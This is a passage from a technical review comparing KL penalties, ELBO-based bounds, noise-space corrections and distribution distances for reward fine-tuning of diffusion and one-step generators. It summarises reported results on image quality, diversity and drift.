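The exponential tilt would give 88% good images, far more than the ordinary path penalty gives. To correct this, Uehara and colleagues also train the distribution of starting noise, with its own KL penalty. At the optimum, the probability of each z is proportional to its original probability times Z(z), which restores the tilt exactly. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) treats the method more rigorously and extends it to other divergences. *Adjoint Matching* objects that the method only shifts the difficulty to a second model, which the developer must train to produce the starting noise.

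Its own solution is a *memoryless* noise schedule, which adds so much noise in the early steps that the finished image no longer depends on z. In the example, the reference model would then produce good images half the time from either start. Z(z) is then the same for every z, so the separate optima add up to the tilt. For the straight-line mixtures above, the schedule is σ² = 2t/(1 − t), the same noise level that makes path KL equal endpoint KL. It grows without limit as t approaches 1, so the first steps erase the starting noise completely.

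The tilt also determines how the policy should move at each moment. The best extra drift is

u = σ² · ∇ ln(average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference model's images from x)

so the policy moves towards positions from which the reference model would be likely to reach a high reward. Simply adding the gradient of the reward to every step doesn't work, as Uehara and colleagues point out, because the reward of a half-finished image is not the expected reward of the finished one. *Adjoint Matching* instead carries the reward's gradient backwards along each sampled path and trains the velocity to match the result. This requires a differentiable reward, which an automatic check such as a text reader may not provide.

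Even when it works perfectly, the method produces the base distribution tilted by the *proxy* reward, so it removes an error in the optimisation but not any error in the reward itself.

### Likelihoods and lower bounds

A flow model's deterministic sampler has a computable density, so a developer could in principle estimate the endpoint KL directly, but this would take far more computation than the path KL. Ai and colleagues report that computing a likelihood takes 100 to 1,000 network evaluations per image. At that rate, computing the likelihood of 24 images under both models would take 4,800 to 48,000 evaluations, while the path KL of the same images, at 50 steps each, needs 1,200 extra ones. The deterministic sampler's density also matches that of the random sampler used in training only as long as the velocities remain exact.

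Many recent methods use the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO, which takes much less computation. They add a random amount of noise to a finished image and measure how well the network predicts that noise. With suitable weights, the average squared error gives a lower bound on ln p(y), up to a constant. The calculation needs no sampling path, so it works however the image was made. Passaro and colleagues cite training up to about 50 times faster than with path-based methods, at comparable reward and image quality.

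For a KL penalty, however, one needs the log *ratio*, and subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a bound of any kind. Write gap_p(y) for the amount by which the policy's ELBO falls below ln p(y), and gap_q(y) for the same amount under the reference. Then

ELBO_p(y) − ELBO_q(y) = ln[p(y)/q(y)] − gap_p(y) + gap_q(y)

Suppose the true log ratio is 10 nats, and we estimate it by subtracting the reference model's lower bound on log-likelihood from the policy's. If the policy's bound is 3 nats below its true log-likelihood and the reference model's is 8 nats below, the estimate is 15 nats. If the gaps are 12 and 2, the estimate is zero. Pretraining made the reference model's gap small, but reward training may widen the policy's, and the estimate would then be too low just when the policy had drifted. Many developers also replace the correct weights in the bound with a constant, and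 then neither term has to be a lower bound.

*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) trains on groups of scored images, using this difference in place of the log ratio and penalising its square. For a group of N images, the optimal difference for one image is N · w/(2λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty and w is the image's share of the group's total exp(reward/temperature), minus 1/N. With four images, a share of 70% and λ = 10, the optimal difference is 0.09. Because these optimal values are bounded, Wang and colleagues can derive a limit on KL, but only by assuming that the difference is proportional to the true log ratio. They describe the limit as intuition, not an exact guarantee.

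### Diffusion language models

The same difficulty arises for language models that don't write from left to right. A *masked diffusion* language model starts with every token hidden and fills in the positions over many steps, in an order set by the sampler. The probability of the finished text is a sum over every order that could have produced it. If the model reveals one token at a time, a text of 128 tokens has about 10²¹⁵ possible orders.

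*Improving Discrete Diffusion Unmasking Policies Beyond Explicit Reference Policies* (Hong, An and colleagues, 2025) therefore penalises the KL between whole trajectories. It freezes LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model, and trains a small network to choose which position to fill next. The reference is a simple rule, such as choosing at random from the five positions where LLaDA is most confident.

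Trajectory KL is again an upper bound on endpoint KL, and it can be very loose. Suppose the language model's predictions were perfectly consistent, so that the order in which it filled positions did not affect the distribution of finished texts. A policy that always filled positions from left to right would then have zero endpoint KL from a reference that filled them in random order. Its trajectory KL over 128 tokens would be 496 nats, the logarithm of the number of possible orders.

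Deterministic references are a problem here too. One common rule always fills the position with the highest confidence and gives every other position probability zero, so the KL is infinite if the policy gives any of them some probability. For this reference, the group instead uses a cross-entropy penalty, which measures how much probability the policy gives to the rule's choice and stays finite.

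With that penalty, the trained policy filled 81.7% of the blanks in a set of Sudoku puzzles correctly, compared with 70.5% for the confidence rule. With the trajectory KL, accuracy on school maths problems rose from 68.4% to 70.3%. Removing the penalty lowered final accuracy on both tasks. The group suggests that the penalty stops the policy from settling too early on one order. The rewards mostly came from checking answers, and the language model itself never changed, so the experiments provide little evidence about how well a trajectory penalty prevents reward hacking.

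### Evidence from image training

The most direct evidence on reward hacking comes from image models. In the Flow-GRPO experiment described at the start, a path KL penalty preserved image quality with almost no loss of text accuracy, but training took longer. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared training with and without a penalty for the same number of steps, also using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One reward measured the accuracy of rendered text, and the other, GenEval, checked whether an image contained the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The preference score in the table is from HPSv3, a learned model of human preferences that was not used in training.

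| Training | Text accuracy, 600 steps | Preference score | Diversity | GenEval, 2,000 steps | Preference score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without its diversity bonus | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.9 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
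| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The ordinary penalty preserved quality and diversity on both tasks, and the preference score rose slightly, but the penalty also slowed learning. Part of the gap in the trained reward would probably close with more steps, as it did in the Flow-GRPO run, so the table is better evidence that the penalty slows training than that it limits the reward the model can eventually reach.

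GARDO tries to avoid that drawback by penalising only the images whose reward is most doubtful. An image's doubt is the share of the batch it outscores on the trained reward, minus the average share it outscores on two other reward models. For example, an image that outscores 95% of the batch on text accuracy but averages only 40% on the other two models has a doubt of 0.55. GARDO penalises roughly the 10% of images with the highest doubt, using a larger β of 0.04. It also replaces the reference with the current policy from time to time, a form of the reference resets used for language models, and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

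The full method matched the speed of unpenalised training and lost much less quality. But it did not remove the trade-off on GenEval, where its preference score of 9.27 was below both the original model's and the ordinary penalty's. Without the diversity bonus the score was only 8.61, so selective penalties and resets were not enough alone. The method also depends on the other two reward models, because an exploit that fools all three would be treated as trustworthy and escape the penalty. Nor does it limit the total KL from the original model, since it leaves about 90% of the images unpenalised and keeps moving the reference.

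He et al. also tested how much the penalty limits new abilities. They trained the model to draw between one and nine objects and then asked for ten, which the original model managed 1% of the time. Accuracy on ten objects was 9% with β = 0.04, 27% with β = 0.01, 28% with no penalty and 38% with GARDO. Compared with no penalty, the weaker penalty barely reduced accuracy on ten objects, but it lowered accuracy on the trained range from 77% to 56%.

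The best coefficient can differ greatly between models, which makes it harder to choose than these results suggest. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) trained two models on learned preference scores, with a penalty on the squared difference in predicted noise. Stable Diffusion XL produced good images at a coefficient of 10, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. Each setting took 32 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, so a thorough search takes a lot of compute.

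The breakdown is odd because a larger coefficient on an exact KL penalty should only hold the model closer to the reference, which produces normal images. The training procedure is the more likely cause, perhaps because a large coefficient makes the updates too big or because the group calculated gradients through only the last few steps. They didn't isolate the cause.

Jena and colleagues also object to penalising every step equally. They found that early steps settle the broad composition of an image and late ones add fine detail, so a penalty meant to preserve variety should be strongest early on. KL instead weights late steps most heavily. When the sampler exactly reverses the noising process, the weight (1 − t)/t rises from 0.11 at t = 0.9, near the start of generation, to 9 at t = 0.1, near the end. The unweighted velocity anchor approximates KL less faithfully but comes closer to what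 they recommend. Their own method requires no penalty during training. It follows the reference model's predictions in the early steps of generation and gradually shifts to the trained model's. In a user study, it improved both diversity and quality.

Passaro and colleagues tested the effect of a stronger anchor by varying its coefficient in RAM, a fast ELBO-based method. They compared models when each first reached a GenEval score of 0.95, which is fairer than comparing them after equal training. Drift is the Fréchet distance (FID) between 64 images from the trained model and 64 from the reference model for the same prompt. With so few images, FID would be well above zero even for identical models, so only differences between FID values are informative.

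| Anchor coefficient | Drift | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 | 0.163 |
| 2 | 117 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 113 | 0.184 |
| 4 | never reached 0.95 in all three runs | – |

A stronger anchor reduced drift and preserved more variety, but even the best usable setting kept only about 60% of the original model's diversity of 0.302. A single Flow-GRPO model had similar drift, at 114, and a diversity of 0.155. For rendered text, raising the coefficient from 2 to 4 cut drift from 219 to 138, but raising it from 4 to 5 hardly changed it. Not every run reached the target at 3 or 6, so the coefficient's effect was inconsistent. The group therefore kept the velocity anchor for stability and added a penalty on the finished images.

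## What can be penalised in one-step generators, or in the outputs themselves?

A one-step generator has no intermediate steps over which to sum KL divergences, and the probability of its images can't be computed. But its input is a noise vector with a known distribution, the standard Gaussian. Developers can freeze the generator, train a second network to change the noise, and penalise the KL divergence of the changed noise from the Gaussian. If they want to retrain the generator itself, they can compare its images with the reference model's after adding noise to both, or measure some other distance between the two sets of images.

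### Noise KL as an upper bound

Take two distributions of noise and pass both through the same frozen generator. The *data-processing inequality* guarantees that

KL between the images ≤ KL between the noises

The proof uses the same decomposition as for sampling paths. The noise KL equals the image KL plus the average KL between the two distributions over noise vectors that lead to the same image. That average is never negative, so the noise KL is at least as large as the image KL.

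The two sides are equal if every noise vector gives a different image. The bound is loose when the noise changes in ways that don't affect the image. Suppose a generator doesn't use 100 of its noise numbers, and the policy shifts each of them by 0.5. The noise KL is then 12.5 nats, although the images haven't changed.

A well-trained policy has no reason to waste KL like this. The ideal noise distribution reweights each noise vector z by the reward of its image g(z):

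t(z) = Gaussian density of z · exp(r(g(z))/β) / Z

Noise drawn from t gives images that follow the exponential tilt exactly. Because the weight depends only on the image, noise vectors that produce the same image keep their relative probabilities, and the bound becomes an equality. A KL penalty on the noise therefore has the same optimum as one on the images. This avoids the bias of path KL with fixed starting noise, because here the policy changes the starting noise.

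Freezing the generator also keeps its images on the same surface, so the KL can't become infinite just because the surface has moved.

### A learned correction

In *Noise Hypernetworks*, Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025) train a network f that adds a correction to the noise, so the generator receives z + f(z). If this map is smooth and one-to-one, the exact KL from the Gaussian is the average over z of

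½ · ‖f(z)‖² + tr J(z) − ln |det(I + J(z))|

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f, tr is the sum of its diagonal entries and I is the identity matrix. The determinant is again too expensive to compute, so they keep only the first term, half the mean squared size of the correction.

They justify this with a bound on the dropped terms. Suppose that moving z by some distance never moves f(z) by more than L times that distance, with L below 1. With d noise numbers, the error is then at most d · [−ln(1 − L) − L], or about dL²/2 for small L. They call the error negligible if L is small, but L has to be very small when d is large. With 65,536 noise numbers, the bound is 3.3 nats at L = 0.01 and 351 nats at L = 0.1. The actual error may be much lower. Training starts with a correction of zero, and the squared penalty discourages large corrections, but the group acknowledges that nothing in training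 keeps L below 1.

The simplified penalty can be far smaller than the true KL when the policy removes variety. If f shrinks one noise number to 1% of its normal spread, the true KL is 4.1 nats but the squared penalty is only 0.49. If f always sets that number to zero, the true KL is infinite but the penalty is only 0.5. The penalty without the dropped terms is therefore not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the KL between the images.

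The group first tested the method on the one-step image generator SANA-Sprint, with a toy reward for redness. Fine-tuning the generator directly made the images redder but ruined them, and at the normal learning rate the generator soon produced only pure red. The noise correction also raised the redness score, but with little loss on ImageReward, a learned preference score.

They then trained on a mixture of four learned scores for image quality and match to the prompt. The table gives scores on GenEval, which was not part of the reward:

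| Sampling steps | Original SANA-Sprint | Direct fine-tuning | Noise correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Picking the best of 50 images scored 0.79 and took 15 seconds per image. Optimising the noise separately for each image scored 0.81 and took 30 seconds. The learned correction took only 0.3 seconds.

These results favour changing the noise over direct fine-tuning, but they don't show how much the penalty contributed. The fine-tuned models had no comparable KL penalty, and freezing the generator may have prevented most of the damage by itself.

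The correction reduced variety somewhat, though Eyring and colleagues describe diversity as being in the same range as before. Of their two measures, the perceptual distance between images for the same prompt fell by only 3%, but the average similarity of image features rose from 0.780 to 0.825. If we measure diversity as one minus similarity, it fell by about a fifth.

### A bound without the determinant

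Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, add randomness to the correction and obtain a bound that needs neither a one-to-one map nor a determinant. Their network predicts an average correction m(z). The method adds m(z) to the noise, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and rescales the result to the length of the original z. They prove that

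KL of the changed noise ≤ average of ‖m(z)‖² / (2σ²)

The proof starts from the case where m is zero. A standard Gaussian vector is equally likely to point in any direction, whatever its length. A random correction with no preferred direction leaves this true, and rescaling restores the original length, so the result is still a standard Gaussian vector. The same operation on a pair, z and its random correction, can therefore produce either the learned noise or a standard Gaussian. Only the mean of the correction differs, and the KL between the two distributions of pairs is the right-hand side of the bound. The operation can't increase this KL, by the data-processing inequality. Applying the inequality again to the generator shows that the bound also holds for the images.

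The drawback is a looser bound. Shifting all the noise by a constant m, with no randomness, gives a KL of ‖m‖²/2. At σ = 0.2, the value used for images, the bound is 25 times that. A larger σ would tighten the bound, but the random part would then overwhelm the learned correction. In one experiment, the reward gain collapsed once σ exceeded about 1.2.

This method doesn't need the reward's gradient, which the earlier one does. It tries many random corrections to the same noise vector, compares their rewards, and moves the average correction towards the better ones. The table shows results for SDXL-Turbo, another one-step generator, with a separate model trained for each reward:

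| Method | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SDXL-Turbo | 5.34 | 21.93 | 0.76 |
| Eyring and colleagues' correction | 5.38 | 21.95 | 0.94 |
| Kim and colleagues' correction | 5.46 | 22.72 | 1.02 |
| Best of 800 images | 5.71 | 22.99 | 1.20 |
| Kim and colleagues' correction, best of 50 | 5.95 | 23.19 | 1.44 |

The comparison between the two corrections may be unfair to the older one. Both used a small set of trainable weights (rank 16), and Eyring and colleagues had found almost no improvement on SANA-Sprint at that rank. With a larger set on SANA-Sprint, the older correction scored 0.71 on GenEval and the newer one 0.70, compared with 0.67 for the original model in the same tests.

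After 800 training steps, diversity was between 99% and 106% of the original model's on both measures, and two automatic image-quality scores had improved. These results are encouraging, though the reward gains were modest.

Kim and colleagues also trained a noise correction for a one-step generator of protein backbones, again keeping the generator frozen. The reward measured whether one program could design an amino-acid sequence that another program predicted would fold into the generated backbone. The share of backbones that passed rose from 15% to 31% for a smaller generator and from 29% to 42% for a larger one. Searching for good noise separately for each backbone reached 28% and 40%, but took 480 reward evaluations per backbone. Training the correction took about 36,000 evaluations in total, as many as searching for 75 backbones. The generated structures became slightly more similar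 to one another.

### A flow model for the noise

A single correction may be too simple to turn a Gaussian into the ideal noise distribution, which could have many separate peaks. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small flow model to produce the noise. The flow initially turns Gaussian noise into Gaussian noise, and training shifts its output towards noise that earns more reward.

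The penalty keeps the model's velocity close to that of the starting flow. It approximates the noise KL, so it lacks the proof that supports the norm-preserving correction. The group trains with the ELBO instead of the exact log-likelihood, and needed fewer reward evaluations than when it computed likelihoods along sampling paths.

They tested the method on images, text and proteins. The table compares it with picking the best of several outputs, and gives inference time as a multiple of the original model's:

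| Task and reward | Original | Best-of-n | Learned noise | Time, best-of-n | Time, learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, aesthetic score | 6.09 | 6.57 (n = 32) | 6.46 | 44 | 2.6 |
| Text, staying on a topic | 0.14 | 0.96 (n = 64) | 0.94 | 218 | 2.5 |
| Proteins, mix of structures | −0.85 | −0.29 (n = 256) | 0.81 | 260 | 2.2 |

Direct fine-tuning did much worse on quality than learned noise. In text, it raised the topic score only a little and caused repetition, whereas learned noise kept fluency and word variety close to the original model's. In four-step image generation, fine-tuning with Flow-GRPO raised the reward but sharply reduced diversity and how well the images matched the prompt. In proteins, direct fine-tuning left no backbone for which a program could design a working sequence, while learned noise preserved far more usable backbones.

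### What a frozen generator cannot learn

Changing the noise can only make some of the generator's existing outputs more common and others rarer, so it cannot produce a legible ten-word sign if no noise vector already does. Shin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point out that it applies to every method that aims for the exponential tilt, since the tilt gives zero probability to anything the reference model never produces. They expect the limit to matter less as generators improve.

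In practice the limit is stricter for a frozen generator than for a retrained one. A retrained generator can learn a new skill even under a penalty, because common penalties only approximate the KL between images. The limit also helps safety, because outputs that the frozen generator can't produce stay impossible.

The KL between noise distributions also bounds the KL between image distributions, so the earlier limit on rare events applies. That limit is as weak here as it is for text, so rare outputs can still become common.

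### Retraining the generator

If the generator's own weights change, the noise distribution stays fixed and no longer measures anything. Luo (2024), in *Diff-Instruct++*, penalises the difference between noised images instead. Let p_t be the distribution of the generator's images after adding an amount t of random noise, and q_t the same for a reference diffusion model. The penalty is the *integral KL*,

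∫ w(t) · KL(p_t ‖ q_t) dt

where w(t) sets the weight of each noise level. The added noise spreads both distributions over the whole space, so each term can be finite even when the clean images lie on separate thin surfaces.

Training with this penalty doesn't require computing its value. Its gradient depends only on the difference between two *scores*, where a score is the direction in which an image's log probability rises fastest. The reference diffusion model learned to estimate its own score in pretraining. To estimate the generator's score, Luo trains a second diffusion model, called a teaching assistant, on the generator's latest images. Each update moves the generator's images towards higher reward and towards regions to which the reference assigns a higher probability than the assistant does.

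The quality of the penalty therefore depends on the assistant. If the generator changes faster than the assistant can track it, the estimated gradient is for an earlier version of the generator. The method also doesn't give a running value in nats that a developer could compare with a budget.

Even a perfectly computed integral KL would not cap the KL between clean images. By the data-processing inequality, adding noise cannot increase the KL, so each KL(p_t ‖ q_t) is at most the KL between the clean images. If the weights add up to one, the integral KL is therefore a lower bound on the image KL, whereas a noise-space penalty is an upper bound. In the earlier example of two line segments 0.01 apart, the KL between the clean points is infinite, but adding noise of standard deviation 0.1 reduces it to 0.005 nats.

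Luo trained one-step generators with ImageReward as the reward. In the generator based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, increasing the reward's weight from 0 to 100 and then 1,000 raised ImageReward from 0.29 to 0.46 and 0.82. A separate aesthetic score rose from 5.26 to 5.78, while the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell from 30.64 to 30.30. Increasing the reward's weight made the penalty relatively weaker, but every run included the penalty, so these results don't show the effect of removing it.

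The method needs a reward with a gradient, so it can't use rewards that count objects or check spelling. In *TDM-R1*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead train a differentiable stand-in for the reward from comparisons between groups of images. They keep a KL penalty on noised images, arguing that a penalty on every point of the sampling path is needlessly strict. Their four-step generator's GenEval score rose from 61% to 92%, while the model it came from scores 63% with 80 evaluations. They report no drop in its scores on measures outside the reward. The stand-in is another proxy, so the generator could exploit its errors as well as those of the original reward.

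### Distances between sets of images

One can also give up on KL and compare the images directly. Passaro and colleagues do this by maximising

average reward − λ · R(p)

where R(p) is some measure of how the policy's whole distribution p differs from the reference, and λ sets its strength.

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward for each image, but R describes the whole distribution. The program therefore computes how fast R would change if the policy produced that image slightly more often, and adds the negative of that rate to the image's reward. This extra reward depends on what else the policy currently produces, so the program has to recompute it during training. If there is also an exact KL penalty, the optimum is again an exponential tilt, with the extra reward added to the original one.

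*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares typical distances within and between two sets of images. The version used here gives an image x the extra reward

average distance from x to the policy's images − average distance from x to the reference's images

An image's extra reward is its average distance from the policy's other images minus its average distance from the reference's images. In the earlier two-output example, the policy gives A 90% of the time and the reference gives each output half the time. If A and B are one unit apart, A's extra reward is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 and B's is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which pushes B's probability under the policy back up towards the reference's.

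The *Fréchet distance* compares only the average and the covariance of image features taken from a neural network. With a single feature f, the extra reward is

−2 · (μ_p − μ_q) · f − (1 − σ_q/σ_p) · (f − μ_p)²

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation under the policy (p) and the reference (q). The first term pushes the policy's average back towards the reference's. The second restores the spread. If the policy's images vary half as much as the reference's, the bracket 1 − σ_q/σ_p is −1, and an image earns more the further it is from the average.

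*DreamSim diversity* compares images using features that match people's judgements of visual similarity. Each image's extra reward is the negative of its average similarity to the policy's other images. The formula doesn't include the reference model, so it encourages any kind of variety, including kinds the reference model lacked.

The group added each of the three distances to RAM, the ELBO-based method from the previous section, and kept the velocity anchor. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which generates images in many steps, but the distances need only the finished images. The MMD version used the model's own latents, with eight reference images per prompt, and needed no extra network. The table compares models at equal reward, 0.95 on GenEval or 0.96 on rendered text. Results are averages over three runs, and drift is measured as in the previous section.

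| Training | GenEval: drift | GenEval: diversity | Text: drift | Text: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
| Best velocity anchor alone | 113 | 0.184 | 137 | 0.192 |
| With MMD | 111 | 0.200 | 125 | 0.197 |
| With Fréchet distance | 111 | 0.199 | 121 | 0.213 |
| With DreamSim diversity | 115 | 0.218 | 136 | 0.224 |

The gains are real but moderate. On GenEval, the differences in drift are within the variation between runs, and even the most varied model kept only 72% of the original's diversity. Drift fell more clearly on rendered text, although the Fréchet version is trained on the same kind of distance used to measure drift. At a higher GenEval target of 0.96, which only one setting of the anchor reached, DreamSim raised diversity from 0.174 to 0.225.

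The extra rewards added 3% to 9% to the time per training step. The total time to reach the target could increase by more, because the pull towards the reference also slows learning. Compared with the best anchor alone, the MMD version needed 7% more time on GenEval and 22% more on text, while DreamSim needed 9% more on GenEval and 1% more on text.

For a one-step generator, the extra reward alone isn't enough, because this kind of training also needs an estimate of how the weights affect each image's log probability. A developer could avoid needing this estimate by using the extra reward in a noise-space method, or by differentiating the distance through the generator.

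### Rare failures barely register

Unlike the KL between implicit generators, these distances can be estimated from ordinary samples, and they change gradually as the images change. But a small distance doesn't guarantee that bad outputs are rare.

Suppose the policy copies the reference 99% of the time and otherwise produces a grotesque image that the reference never produces. The KL divergence is infinite, but the squared MMD, which the penalty uses, is only one ten-thousandth of what it would be if every image were grotesque, because it shrinks with the square of the failure rate. The extra penalty on each grotesque image also shrinks, in proportion to the failure rate. If only one image in a training group is grotesque, its average distance to the rest of the group is about the same as its average distance to the reference images. The two distances cancel in the penalty, so on average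 that image receives no penalty.

The Fréchet distance can miss such failures completely. Suppose one feature follows a standard Gaussian under the reference, while under the policy it is 0 in 99% of images and +10 or −10, with equal chance, in the rest. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Fréchet distance on that feature is zero. Yet 1% of the policy's images are ten standard deviations from the mean, which would happen about once in 10²³ images under the reference. DreamSim diversity may even favour failures if each one looks different.

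A noise KL with a proved bound is the only available penalty for one-step generators that extends KL's guarantees about impossible and very rare outputs to the images. Output distances are better suited to preserving variety and overall style, which a KL penalty measures poorly.
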